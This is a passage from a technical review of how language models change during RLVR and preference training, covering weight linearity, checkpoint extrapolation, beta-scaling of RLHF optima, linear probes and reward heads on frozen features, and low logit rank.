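Training on hard problems did have a different effect on the range of problems the model could solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a problem solved 1% of the time has a pass@128 of about 72%. After 512 training steps, average pass@128 on three sets of test problems was as follows.

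| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Full dataset | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
| Hard problems only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Easy problems only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |

Training on hard problems beat training on the full dataset on all three tests, but its advantage over the starting model is much less certain. The gain on MATH-500 was one problem out of 500, the Minerva score fell, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration only once. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model trained on hard problems again outscored the one trained on the full dataset on every test, but it scored below the starting model on two of the three.

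When they extended training on the hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearization began to break down. Overall pass@128 fell because the model was forgetting how to solve problems it could already solve. On problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, pass@128 kept rising, and it rose more than when they trained on the full dataset. They think the model had to leave the lazy regime to learn these problems. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not hold the features fixed to see whether the new successes would disappear. If they are right, theorems for log-linear policies that use the starting model's gradients as features best describe the earlier part of RLVR, and become less reliable as the model learns to solve problems it previously could not.

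## Straight-line change in weights and log-probabilities

During RLVR, most weights and most token log-probabilities change steadily enough that researchers can estimate later checkpoints from earlier ones. This doesn't show that a transformer behaves like a log-linear policy, because steady change over time doesn't imply that outputs are linear in the weights. The formula for the RLHF optimum allows a sharper test because it predicts how the policy changes with $\beta$. Experiments agree with this prediction fairly well for small changes in $\beta$ and less well for large ones.

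### Linear in the weights, or linear in time

The model $f(x)=wx$ is linear in its weight, but gradient descent on squared loss moves $w$ more and more slowly as it nears its target, so $w$ plotted against time is a curve. Weights can also change at a constant rate while the output does not. If both weights of $f(x)=abx$ grow from 1 at a constant rate $c$, the output at time $t$ is $(1+ct)^2x$, which is quadratic in $t$.

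Researchers usually measure straightness with $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation over training that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. A quantity can have a high $R^2$ even if its path curves a lot. If a weight approaches its final value exponentially and has covered 95% of the distance by the end of training, its $R^2$ is still about 0.88. A random walk with no drift has an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average.

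### Straight lines during RLVR

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a line to each weight's path over training. (This is a different paper from the one on kernels during financial and medical fine-tuning.) They counted 13 settings, consisting of 12 reinforcement learning runs on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights and one SFT run for comparison. A selection:

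| Model | Training | Median $R^2$, weights | Median $R^2$, token log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, learning rate 10 times higher | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, plain gradient descent | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.868 | 0.829 |
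| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO on instruction following | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 0.426 | 0.344 |

To track the log-probabilities, they had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition mathematics problems. They kept this text fixed and recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to each token. The log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of tokens inside calculations hardly changed. The log-probabilities that changed most tended to follow the straightest lines. The method doesn't cover text that only the trained model would write.

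The SFT run used a different model, a different dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times that of most of the RLVR runs, so any of these, rather than SFT itself, could explain its low $R^2$.

A network's outputs may not change linearly even when its weights do. If a layer's weights and its input both change linearly in $t$, their product contains a term in $t^2$. Wang and colleagues measured that term in a representative layer and found it negligible. This is some evidence that the network is close to linear over the distance that RLVR moves its weights.

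### Noise as an explanation

Wang and colleagues rejected three possible causes of the straight paths. The paths stayed straight without the Adam optimizer and without SFT before reinforcement learning. Small updates didn't explain them either, because weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average $R^2$ above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 42% to 32% but left the paths about as straight.

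Their own explanation for the straight-line change is noise in the training signal. RLVR gives every token in a response the same credit, depending only on whether the final answer is right. They argue that rare patterns get lost in this noise, so training keeps strengthening the common ones in a nearly constant direction. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the loss, either for single tokens or for whole sequences. Median $R^2$ rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token-level reversals and to 0.568 with sequence-level reversals, but fell again when they added more noise.

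So noise can straighten the path, but even the noisy SFT runs were still much less linear than the least linear RLVR run. The test also slowed learning, which may account for some of the straightening. If a fraction $p$ of the signs flip, the average gradient is multiplied by $1-2p$, so the model makes less progress, and the early part of a levelling-off curve is straighter than the whole.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified GRPO with no clipping or KL penalty and one success rate $p$ for all prompts. Let $v$ be the starting model's average gradient of log-probability over correct responses, $\Sigma$ the covariance of those gradients, and $\delta$ the change in the weights. Then the expected gradient $g$ satisfies

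$$\Big\|\,g(\theta)-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;v\,\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{(\|\Sigma\|+2\kappa)\,\|\delta\|+2CG\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the log-probability gradients change with the weights, $G$ is the largest such gradient at the start, and $C$ is a curvature constant. The reasoning is short. GRPO pushes correct responses up and incorrect ones down. A policy's log-probability gradients average to zero over its own responses, so the push away from incorrect responses can be rewritten as a push towards correct ones. At the start of training, $g$ therefore points exactly along $v$. The bound limits how far it can turn as the weights move.

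The theorem concerns direction, not speed. The factor $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ grows from 0.5 to 2 as the success rate $p$ rises from 20% to 80%, so plain gradient descent would speed up fourfold along the line.

A larger difficulty is that the proof assumes the lazy regime, in which gradients barely change, and its bound is useful only when $\delta$ is small, but the experiments reject small updates as the cause of the straight-line change. The two are not strictly contradictory, because gradients can stay stable while weights move a long way, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the terms in the bound. The bound also contains no noise term, since $g$ is an average. The same assumption would keep SFT straight too, because the SFT gradient is an average over fixed responses and could drift from its starting value by at most $\kappa\|\delta\|$. The theorem could explain why SFT is less straight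 only if SFT moved further, and that explanation would again depend on the size of the updates.

### One direction carries most of the gain

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked at the shape of the change instead of its timing. They used singular value decomposition to write the change in each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

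$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

and kept only the largest. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. They enlarged the piece until it was as big as the full change, added it to the starting model, and found that it reached 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance on average. Results on MATH-500 varied greatly with the kind of training:

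| Training | Average size of the change | Rank-1 part's share of that size | Accuracy relative to the fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| Distillation on the model's own samples | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on fixed samples | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

The rank-1 part was only about a fifth the size of the DAPO update, so Cai and colleagues enlarged it roughly fivefold. Their result shows that this direction is sufficient, not that the rest of the update was negligible. The last column is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the improvement, so a score of 2.5% means that the enlarged piece made the model far worse than the base model.

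Reports of linearization tests on RLVR models do not include how far the weights moved. Here, reinforcement learning moved the weights about a thousandth as far as SFT did. If that holds for other RLVR models, their small linearization errors are unsurprising. DPO moved the weights about 80 times as far as DAPO, which is a reason not to extend RLVR results to DPO.

A rank-1 change with fixed directions leaves one adjustable number per weight matrix, or a few hundred in all. For theorems whose data requirements grow with the number of features, this could lower the requirement if the directions were known in advance. Cai and colleagues found the directions by training the full model first, and a learner that has to find them from data can't assume the lower requirement.

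Their second claim, that the rank-1 part changes linearly, is based on an average $R^2$ of 0.914. This comes from a regression relating the vectors $u_1$ to the checkpoints' accuracy, not to training steps. It is also weak evidence, because this kind of regression fits even random vectors almost perfectly when they have many more coordinates than there are checkpoints.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, did use training steps. For each weight matrix, they stacked the changes at successive checkpoints and found the single direction that best described the whole path. Progress along it was nearly linear, with $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices, although the raw path was curved. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decomposition picks out the smoothest part of any path, and even a random walk in many dimensions would give an $R^2$ of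 about 0.96. The direction also predicts later checkpoints, which is better evidence because a random walk's direction would not.

### Predicting later checkpoints

Wang and colleagues extended a straight line through two checkpoints, using either their weights or their logits. When they used weights, performance on AIME 2024 rose as they extended the line further, then fell. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, it peaked at a predicted step of about 900. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with distance. Alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of extrapolation limited these errors, and accuracy passed 38% after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

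Extending the logits gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for standard training. The gain is useful, but it also shows that the extrapolation did not predict the trained model exactly, since an exact prediction would have had the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that extrapolation avoids damage that real training does late in the run.

Wei and colleagues compared both methods with their own method, RELEX, which extends the line along the single best direction. They trained with GRPO for 500 steps on the MATH dataset and applied each method using the first 15% to 20% of training. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

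| Model | Before training | Full RLVR | Extended logits | Extended weights | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 87.4 |

If a network's logits were linear in its weights, extending the weights and extending the logits by the same ratio would produce the same model. Here the two resulting models differed by 3.6 to 5.5 points. The logits were therefore not linear in the weights over the extrapolated distance, even though the weights were predictable over time.

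### What halving β should do

At the RLHF optimum, a response's log-probability difference from the reference policy is $r/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt, so dividing $\beta$ by $\lambda$ multiplies the difference by $\lambda$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this relation. It lets anyone who has the reference model and one trained model compute the optimum at any other $\beta$ without knowing the reward. Take three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2:

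| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at $\beta=1$ | Log difference | Optimum at $\beta=0.5$ | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0.037 | −2.61 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 0.163 | −0.61 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 0.801 | 1.39 |

Doubling the first set of differences gives −2.05, −0.05 and 1.95. Subtracting 0.56 from each gives the second set, up to rounding.

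The prediction is a strong test because it has no constants to fit, but it doesn't specifically test log-linear policies. Any class of policies that contains both optima will satisfy it if training finds them, and a log-linear policy that can't represent the optimum may violate it.

### Why token-by-token scaling is approximate

Like $Z(x)$, the constant $c(x)$ is out of reach for real text, so Liu and colleagues apply the rule to each next token instead, sampling from

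$$\text{softmax}\big(\lambda h_\theta+(1-\lambda)h_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained and reference models.

Suppose response A starts with "No", while B and C start with "Yes" and differ only in their second token. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy gives "No" probability 0.037, but scaling the first token's logits gives 0.045. Scaling is exact for the second token because nothing follows it. For the first token, the exact rule with $\lambda=2$ uses the average of $e^{2r/\beta}$ over all possible continuations, whereas token-by-token scaling squares the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The square is smaller unless all continuations have the same reward. When $\lambda$ is above 1, token-by-token scaling therefore gives too little weight to openings whose continuations have very different rewards.

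*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses token-by-token amplification and gives a formula for its effect on a fixed response. If $d$ is the log-probability difference being amplified and $\alpha$ the amplification, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\sum_t\Big(d(y_t\mid s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\alpha(\cdot\mid s_t)}\,d(v\mid s_t)\Big).$$

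Exact scaling would subtract one average for the whole prompt, but here the average depends on the text so far, $s_t$.

### Comparing scaled models with retrained ones

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several values of $\beta$. In a toy task, they rewarded summaries with lengths between 40 and 50. The scaled and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths.

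They then trained a summarizer on Reddit posts with $\beta=0.1$ and scaled it to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. When another language model compared summaries of 1,000 posts, the scaled and retrained models had similar win rates, even at the smallest $\beta$. A stricter measure was how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. On this measure, the scaled and retrained models approximately agreed, as predicted, when $\lambda$ was small, but the gap between them grew as $\lambda$ increased.

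Either the token-by-token shortcut or imperfect training could cause that gap. A cleaner test would be to train one model at $\beta$ and another at $\beta/2$, compute how much each model's log-probabilities differ from the reference's for many whole responses to one prompt, and plot the $\beta/2$ differences against the $\beta$ differences. The points should lie on a line of slope 2. None of the experiments discussed here did this.

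At large $\lambda$ the text broke down. A chat model scaled with $\lambda=10$ ran words together, and a model that rewrote lists of arguments began copying them verbatim at $\lambda=5$. One likely reason is that the log differences are unreliable for tokens to which both models assign low probability, and scaling magnifies the errors. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also combines a DPO model with its SFT starting point during generation. It uses a filter to restrict the choice of tokens and performs best at a moderate filter setting. In a study with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, people preferred the method's responses to ordinary greedy DPO output 58.7% of the time.

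Two later papers build on the scaling rule. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) uses it to let users set the strength of alignment anywhere between the reference model and the trained model, or beyond the trained model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a model to imitate the scaled mixture, to avoid running two models at once. Good results from either paper show that the mixture is useful, but not that it matches what retraining at another $\beta$ would produce.

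### Moving the difference to another model

The closed form also implies that two models trained on the same reward with the same $\beta$ should show the same differences, up to a constant for each prompt, even if one is much larger. This is because the difference $r/\beta-\log Z(x)$ depends on the reference policy only through $\log Z(x)$. *Proxy tuning* relies on a similar idea. It subtracts a small model's logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, then adds the result to the logits of a large untuned model.

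*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) reports that the combination beat the small tuned model in every test but one, where it trailed by 0.1%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies the method to bytes, so the models need not share a vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B combined with a difference taken from a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one. These comparisons support the direction of the prediction. Testing its size would require tuning the large model directly and comparing the two sets of log differences.

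### Extrapolating the weights of preference-trained models

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extended the weights instead of the logits. Their method, ExPO, continues along the line from the SFT model to the model after DPO or RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

If logits were linear in the weights, ExPO would be token-by-token scaling with $\lambda=1+\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.5$ would imitate reducing $\beta$ by one third. Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on 12 public models, choosing $\alpha$ for each with a separate reward model. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. On RLVR models, Wei and colleagues found that ExPO fell about 3 to 4 points short of full training on MATH.

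Extrapolation also magnified whatever else the model had learned. When Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to a model trained on 40% of a preference dataset, even a small $\alpha$ made responses much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The closed form also predicts this, because scaling the log difference scales every part of the implicit reward, including a mistaken preference for length.

Using ExPO to extrapolate from a base model through its SFT version made models worse. This also fits the theory. SFT trains a model to match a particular distribution of responses, not to increase a reward, so extrapolating beyond the SFT model overshoots that distribution.

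## Linear structure in hidden states and outputs

A weighted sum of a transformer's frozen hidden states can rank responses fairly well, in some tests almost as well as a weighted sum of features adapted to human preferences. Frozen hidden states seem to work less well for training a policy, since Tomihari (2026) found in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that reinforcement learning on the output layer alone hardly raised the reward.

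Hidden states would be far more convenient features than gradients. A policy that weighted only the final hidden state of each response would have a few thousand features, compared with billions if it used gradients.

Claims about linearity can mean three different things. First, information about a response, such as whether it is correct, may be linearly readable from the hidden states. Second, a fixed linear map may suffice for the task, so that a weighted sum of frozen hidden states performs as well as a network with all its layers trained. Third, the features may stay fixed during training. The log-linear model requires the second and third. Readable information alone doesn't support it, because a probe can detect the information and still be right in only 60% of comparisons, and training can change the features without destroying the information.

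### What a probe and a reward head measure

To fit a linear probe, researchers freeze a network, record a hidden state $h$ for each of many inputs, and look for weights $w$ such that $w^\top h$ predicts a label. If the probe also predicts the label on new inputs, the information is linearly readable from $h$, though the network may not use it.

A linear reward head has the same form, $r_u(x,y)=u^\top h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is usually the hidden state at the end of the response. If the layers below stay frozen, fitting $u$ to comparisons is logistic regression on the differences $h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)$. If the true reward is exactly $u^{*\top}h(x,y)$, the RLHF optimum is a log-linear policy over whole responses with $h$ as its feature map. The accuracy of a reward head trained on frozen layers is therefore a rough measure of realizability for that policy class. This accuracy should be compared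 with that of a fully trained reward model rather than with 100%, because people's choices are noisy. High accuracy doesn't show that a transformer, which generates one token at a time, could represent this policy.

### Probes and their controls

A probe can reach perfect accuracy without detecting the property it was trained to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart, and they reached 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32, about 80% of the way through the network. Differences in the format of the problems explained all of this accuracy, and causal experiments found no link between the separation of the problem types and the model's reasoning.

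Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a stronger control. The probes had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones containing the same alarming words, such as asking how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos compared them with classifiers given only the text, using AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20 on held-out types of prompt and by 0.03 to 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other sources, so they had picked up something beyond vocabulary. They still responded partly to the appearance of harm, because they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts from those other sources that were written to sound harmful.

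Correctness is harder to read from hidden states than harmfulness, at least in mathematics. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fitted probes to hidden states taken after the question and before any answer, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Probes trained on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, transferred to other datasets better than the baselines did. But no method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

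*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested several methods for recognizing correct reasoning on eight target datasets. On average, the model's own likelihood scored 55.1, a linear probe 59.5, a method based on displacements of the hidden state 64.7, and the paper's full method 73.1. The network's internal states therefore contained a good deal of information about correctness that the linear probe did not capture.

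### Reward heads on frozen features

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared frozen and trained layers most directly. It trained reward models on 8,000 examples and tested them on comparisons from the same source and on two other benchmarks.

| What training changed | Same source | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
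| All layers | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| All layers, with regularized hidden states | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

Training all layers improved results on familiar data but worsened them on HHH Alignment. The paper attributes the drop to a randomly initialized head distorting the pretrained features. With enough data, the fully trained model overtakes the frozen one. Kernel regression showed a similar pattern on some classification tasks, where fine-tuning's lead grew with the number of examples. Frozen features look most adequate when data is scarce, and their limits should show on large preference datasets.

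Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, obtained stronger results from frozen features by changing the labels. They first adapted Qwen3 models to 95,017 preference pairs using LoRA, then froze them. Two larger language models scored 18,800 responses for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and five linear probes learned to reproduce the scores from hidden states at six layers. The average of the five outputs served as the reward. These are mean scores over four benchmarks:

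| Reward model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five probes on the adapted model | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| Five probes on the original model | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Five probes on the adapted model, last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| One probe on the adapted model | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Adapted model with its own reward head, no probes | 61.25 | 62.46 |

Adapting the features gained only 1.3 to 2.1 points, so most of the information the probes used was already in the original model. The single probe matches the theory most closely because it passes one weighted sum through an increasing function, and so ranks responses exactly as that sum does. It lost 0.2 to 1.1 points.

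The probes in the last row of the table were also trained on the scores of two stronger models, and the reward head was not, which may explain their apparent advantage over the trained reward model. A fairer test of sufficiency would be to train all the layers on those scores too. On the one benchmark of 1,000 comparisons judged by teachers, the probes on the adapted models agreed with the teachers 61.5% and 64.4% of the time, so a better function of the same text could agree with them much more often.

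"Frozen" often means frozen after training on preferences, as in the main version of this method. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) likewise probes the representations of trained reward models, along six dimensions of preference. A log-linear theorem allows any fixed feature map, so such results bear on whether good linear features exist. They are weaker evidence about the features available to a policy that starts from an SFT model.

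Results from smaller or less carefully trained models are also less encouraging. *OR Else* (2026) froze a 1-billion-weight Llama model and trained a nonlinear head with about a million weights on 8,000 comparisons. The head ranked only 60% to 61% of its own training pairs correctly. Low numerical precision or short training (three passes through the data) may have contributed to the low accuracy, but a head that flexible could in principle have fitted far more of the pairs.

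A frozen head's scores can also depend on shortcuts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a single linear head on altered image captions and applied it unchanged to benchmarks for reward models that handle images. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. But on the safety and bias part of another benchmark, the same method scored 95.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes these scores to response length.

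### When the features move but the probe still works

A probe fitted before further training can keep working even if the features have changed substantially. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the other the developer's chat model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the original prompt set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

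Both can be true because a probe computes $w^\top h$, so it ignores any movement of $h$ perpendicular to $w$. If the separation between the classes rotates by an angle $\alpha$ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\alpha$ of it, which is 87% at 30°. Based on the measured rotations, 82% to 86% should have remained in the distilled models, and Tsatsos found 88% to 98%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it may not reflect the loss. Rotation affects a theorem that relies on the inner products of features much more than it affects AUC.

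Hidden states within a text may also be more stable than the hidden state after it, from which the model forms its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, measuring them by $d'$, the distance between two classes in standard deviations. Within the text, moving a probe between checkpoints lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes transferred only partially, and in one case hardly at all. A policy's next-token probabilities come from the hidden state at that position, so stability elsewhere is weaker evidence for fixed features.

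Reinforcement learning seems to move features less than supervised training does, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also found this. However, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that GRPO substantially reorganized the representation of a distinction, although the distinction remained readable.

### The low rank of logit matrices

Hidden states are not the only place to look for fixed features. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for linear structure in the outputs, without opening the network. They define an extended logit matrix with one row for each history $s$ (any text so far) and one column for each pair of a future $f$ and a next token $v$. Its entry is the log-probability of $v$ after $s$ followed by $f$, minus the average over all tokens in the vocabulary $V$:

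$$L_{s,(f,v)}=\log P(v\mid s\oplus f)-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v'\in V}\log P(v'\mid s\oplus f).$$

If this matrix has rank $d$, every entry is an inner product $a(s)^\top b(f,v)$ of two vectors of length $d$. The history $s$ then affects the entries only through the $d$ numbers in $a(s)$, which are combined linearly. When the future $f$ is empty, the entries always have this form, because a next-token logit is the inner product of a hidden state and an output vector. With a longer future, they need not, because the network processes the history and the future together through its nonlinear layers.

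Golowich and colleagues built matrices from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping 50 likely tokens for each future. The singular values, which give the sizes of a matrix's rank-1 pieces, fell off roughly as a power law, $\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha\approx0.536$ for OLMo-7b on Wikipedia text. Smaller parts of the matrix gave about the same exponent, so Golowich and colleagues expect it to hold for much larger matrices.

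An exponent of one half is the threshold because of how the error adds up. The best rank-$r$ approximation to a matrix of size $n$ leaves a fraction

$$\frac{\sum_{i=r+1}^{n}i^{-2\alpha}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}i^{-2\alpha}}$$

of its squared size unexplained. If $\alpha>1/2$, the sum in the denominator converges as $n$ grows, so some constant rank achieves any desired error however large the matrix becomes. If $\alpha<1/2$, the sum grows without limit. A rank-$r$ approximation then captures a share of about $(r/n)^{1-2\alpha}$, and $r$ must grow in proportion to $n$. The number of possible histories is exponential in their length, so that would be hopeless.

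OLMo-7b's estimated exponent of 0.536 is just on the favorable side of the threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely, explaining half of the squared size would take a rank of about 8,600, and explaining 90% would take a rank of about $4\times10^{13}$. These ranks are "constant" in that they don't depend on the size of the matrix, but they can still be very large. A modest error in the exponent would change them enormously.

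In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, the same researchers (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) measured the error more directly and found that the average error on OLMo2-1b fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$ for ranks $d$ between 5 and 500. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. They also prove that an algorithm can learn an approximately low-rank model efficiently by querying its logits, but they acknowledge that the theorem requires the error to fall as a much higher inverse power of the rank than they measured.

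The structure comes from training. Before OLMo-1b's first training step, the exponent was 0.374, below the threshold. Early in pretraining, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues gave evidence of linear dependence between rows by generating continuations of a prompt from a combination of the model's logits on unrelated or even scrambled prompts.

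This supports the idea that a pretrained model has approximately linear features that reach beyond the next token. It doesn't establish a log-linear policy over whole responses, because the matrix omits the token normalizers, which differ between responses. The matrix also describes the model at only one point in training. Researchers could test whether DPO or RLHF works within the same features by building the matrix before and after that training and checking whether the difference has low rank and lies in directions already present in the original matrix.

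### Implicit and explicit reward models

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a prediction by assuming fixed features, then tested it on models with every layer trainable. They compared two ways to get a reward from a language model. An explicit reward model applies a linear head to the hidden state of the whole response. An implicit reward model uses $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does. Both can start from the same network and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

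Their theory assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, so that training changes only the head $u$ or the output matrix. For the explicit model, a step of size $\eta$ on one comparison changes the reward of another response $(x',y')$ by

$$\eta\,\sigma(-u_\theta)\;h(x',y')^\top\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $u_\theta$ is now the explicit model's reward gap for the training pair. This is the log-linear update with hidden states as features. A paraphrase with a similar hidden state gets a similar change in reward, even if it shares no tokens with the original.

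By contrast, training the implicit model to favor one form of agreement can lower its reward for another. Suppose that responses are one token long and the model gives "yes" probability 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. Training on a comparison that ranks "yes" above "no" raises the logit of "yes" by a small amount and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. The logit of "sure" doesn't change, because its row of the output matrix gets no gradient. But the log-normalizer rises by $0.5-0.1=0.4$ of that amount, so the log-probability of "sure" falls equally, which lowers its reward.

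A sharper result follows from this for one-token responses. If two tokens never appear as responses in training, their output rows don't change, and the shared normalizer cancels when one token's reward is subtracted from the other's. The implicit model therefore rates them equally and has an accuracy of exactly 50%, however good the hidden states are. The explicit model can rank them correctly if the direction that best separates the training pairs also separates the new ones.

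Both models are log-linear in this setting but have different features. In the implicit model, the features of two different tokens are orthogonal, so the model can generalize across prompts but not across tokens. For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over pairs of token positions, where each term is the similarity of two hidden states multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match and can be negative when they differ, particularly when each token is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

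Razin and colleagues first tested this on prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights to prefer agreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, so training had reversed the ranking of almost every paraphrased pair. The theorem's 50% accuracy did not carry over to these longer responses, but the general formula already allowed for a reversal.

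They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on ordinary datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. For chat, the changes of wording were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For mathematics, they used the relevant part of another benchmark.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
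| UltraFeedback | changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | different domain | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | different domain | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The RewardMATH results fit the prediction closely. The two kinds of model were equally accurate on familiar problems, and only the implicit ones fell to chance accuracy when the wording changed. The chat results fit less well. Explicit models were more accurate after rewording but lost more accuracy than implicit ones, 8.7 points against 4.4. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' low accuracy before rewording to differences in wording between the test and training responses. The theory does not explain why implicit models scored 10 points higher than explicit ones on mathematics and code after training on chat.

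A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which may be harder than recognizing them. To test this, the researchers trained implicit and explicit models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model learned to recognize these cycles without learning to generate them. It recognized 99.3% of them in new comparisons, slightly more than the explicit model, but could not produce any.

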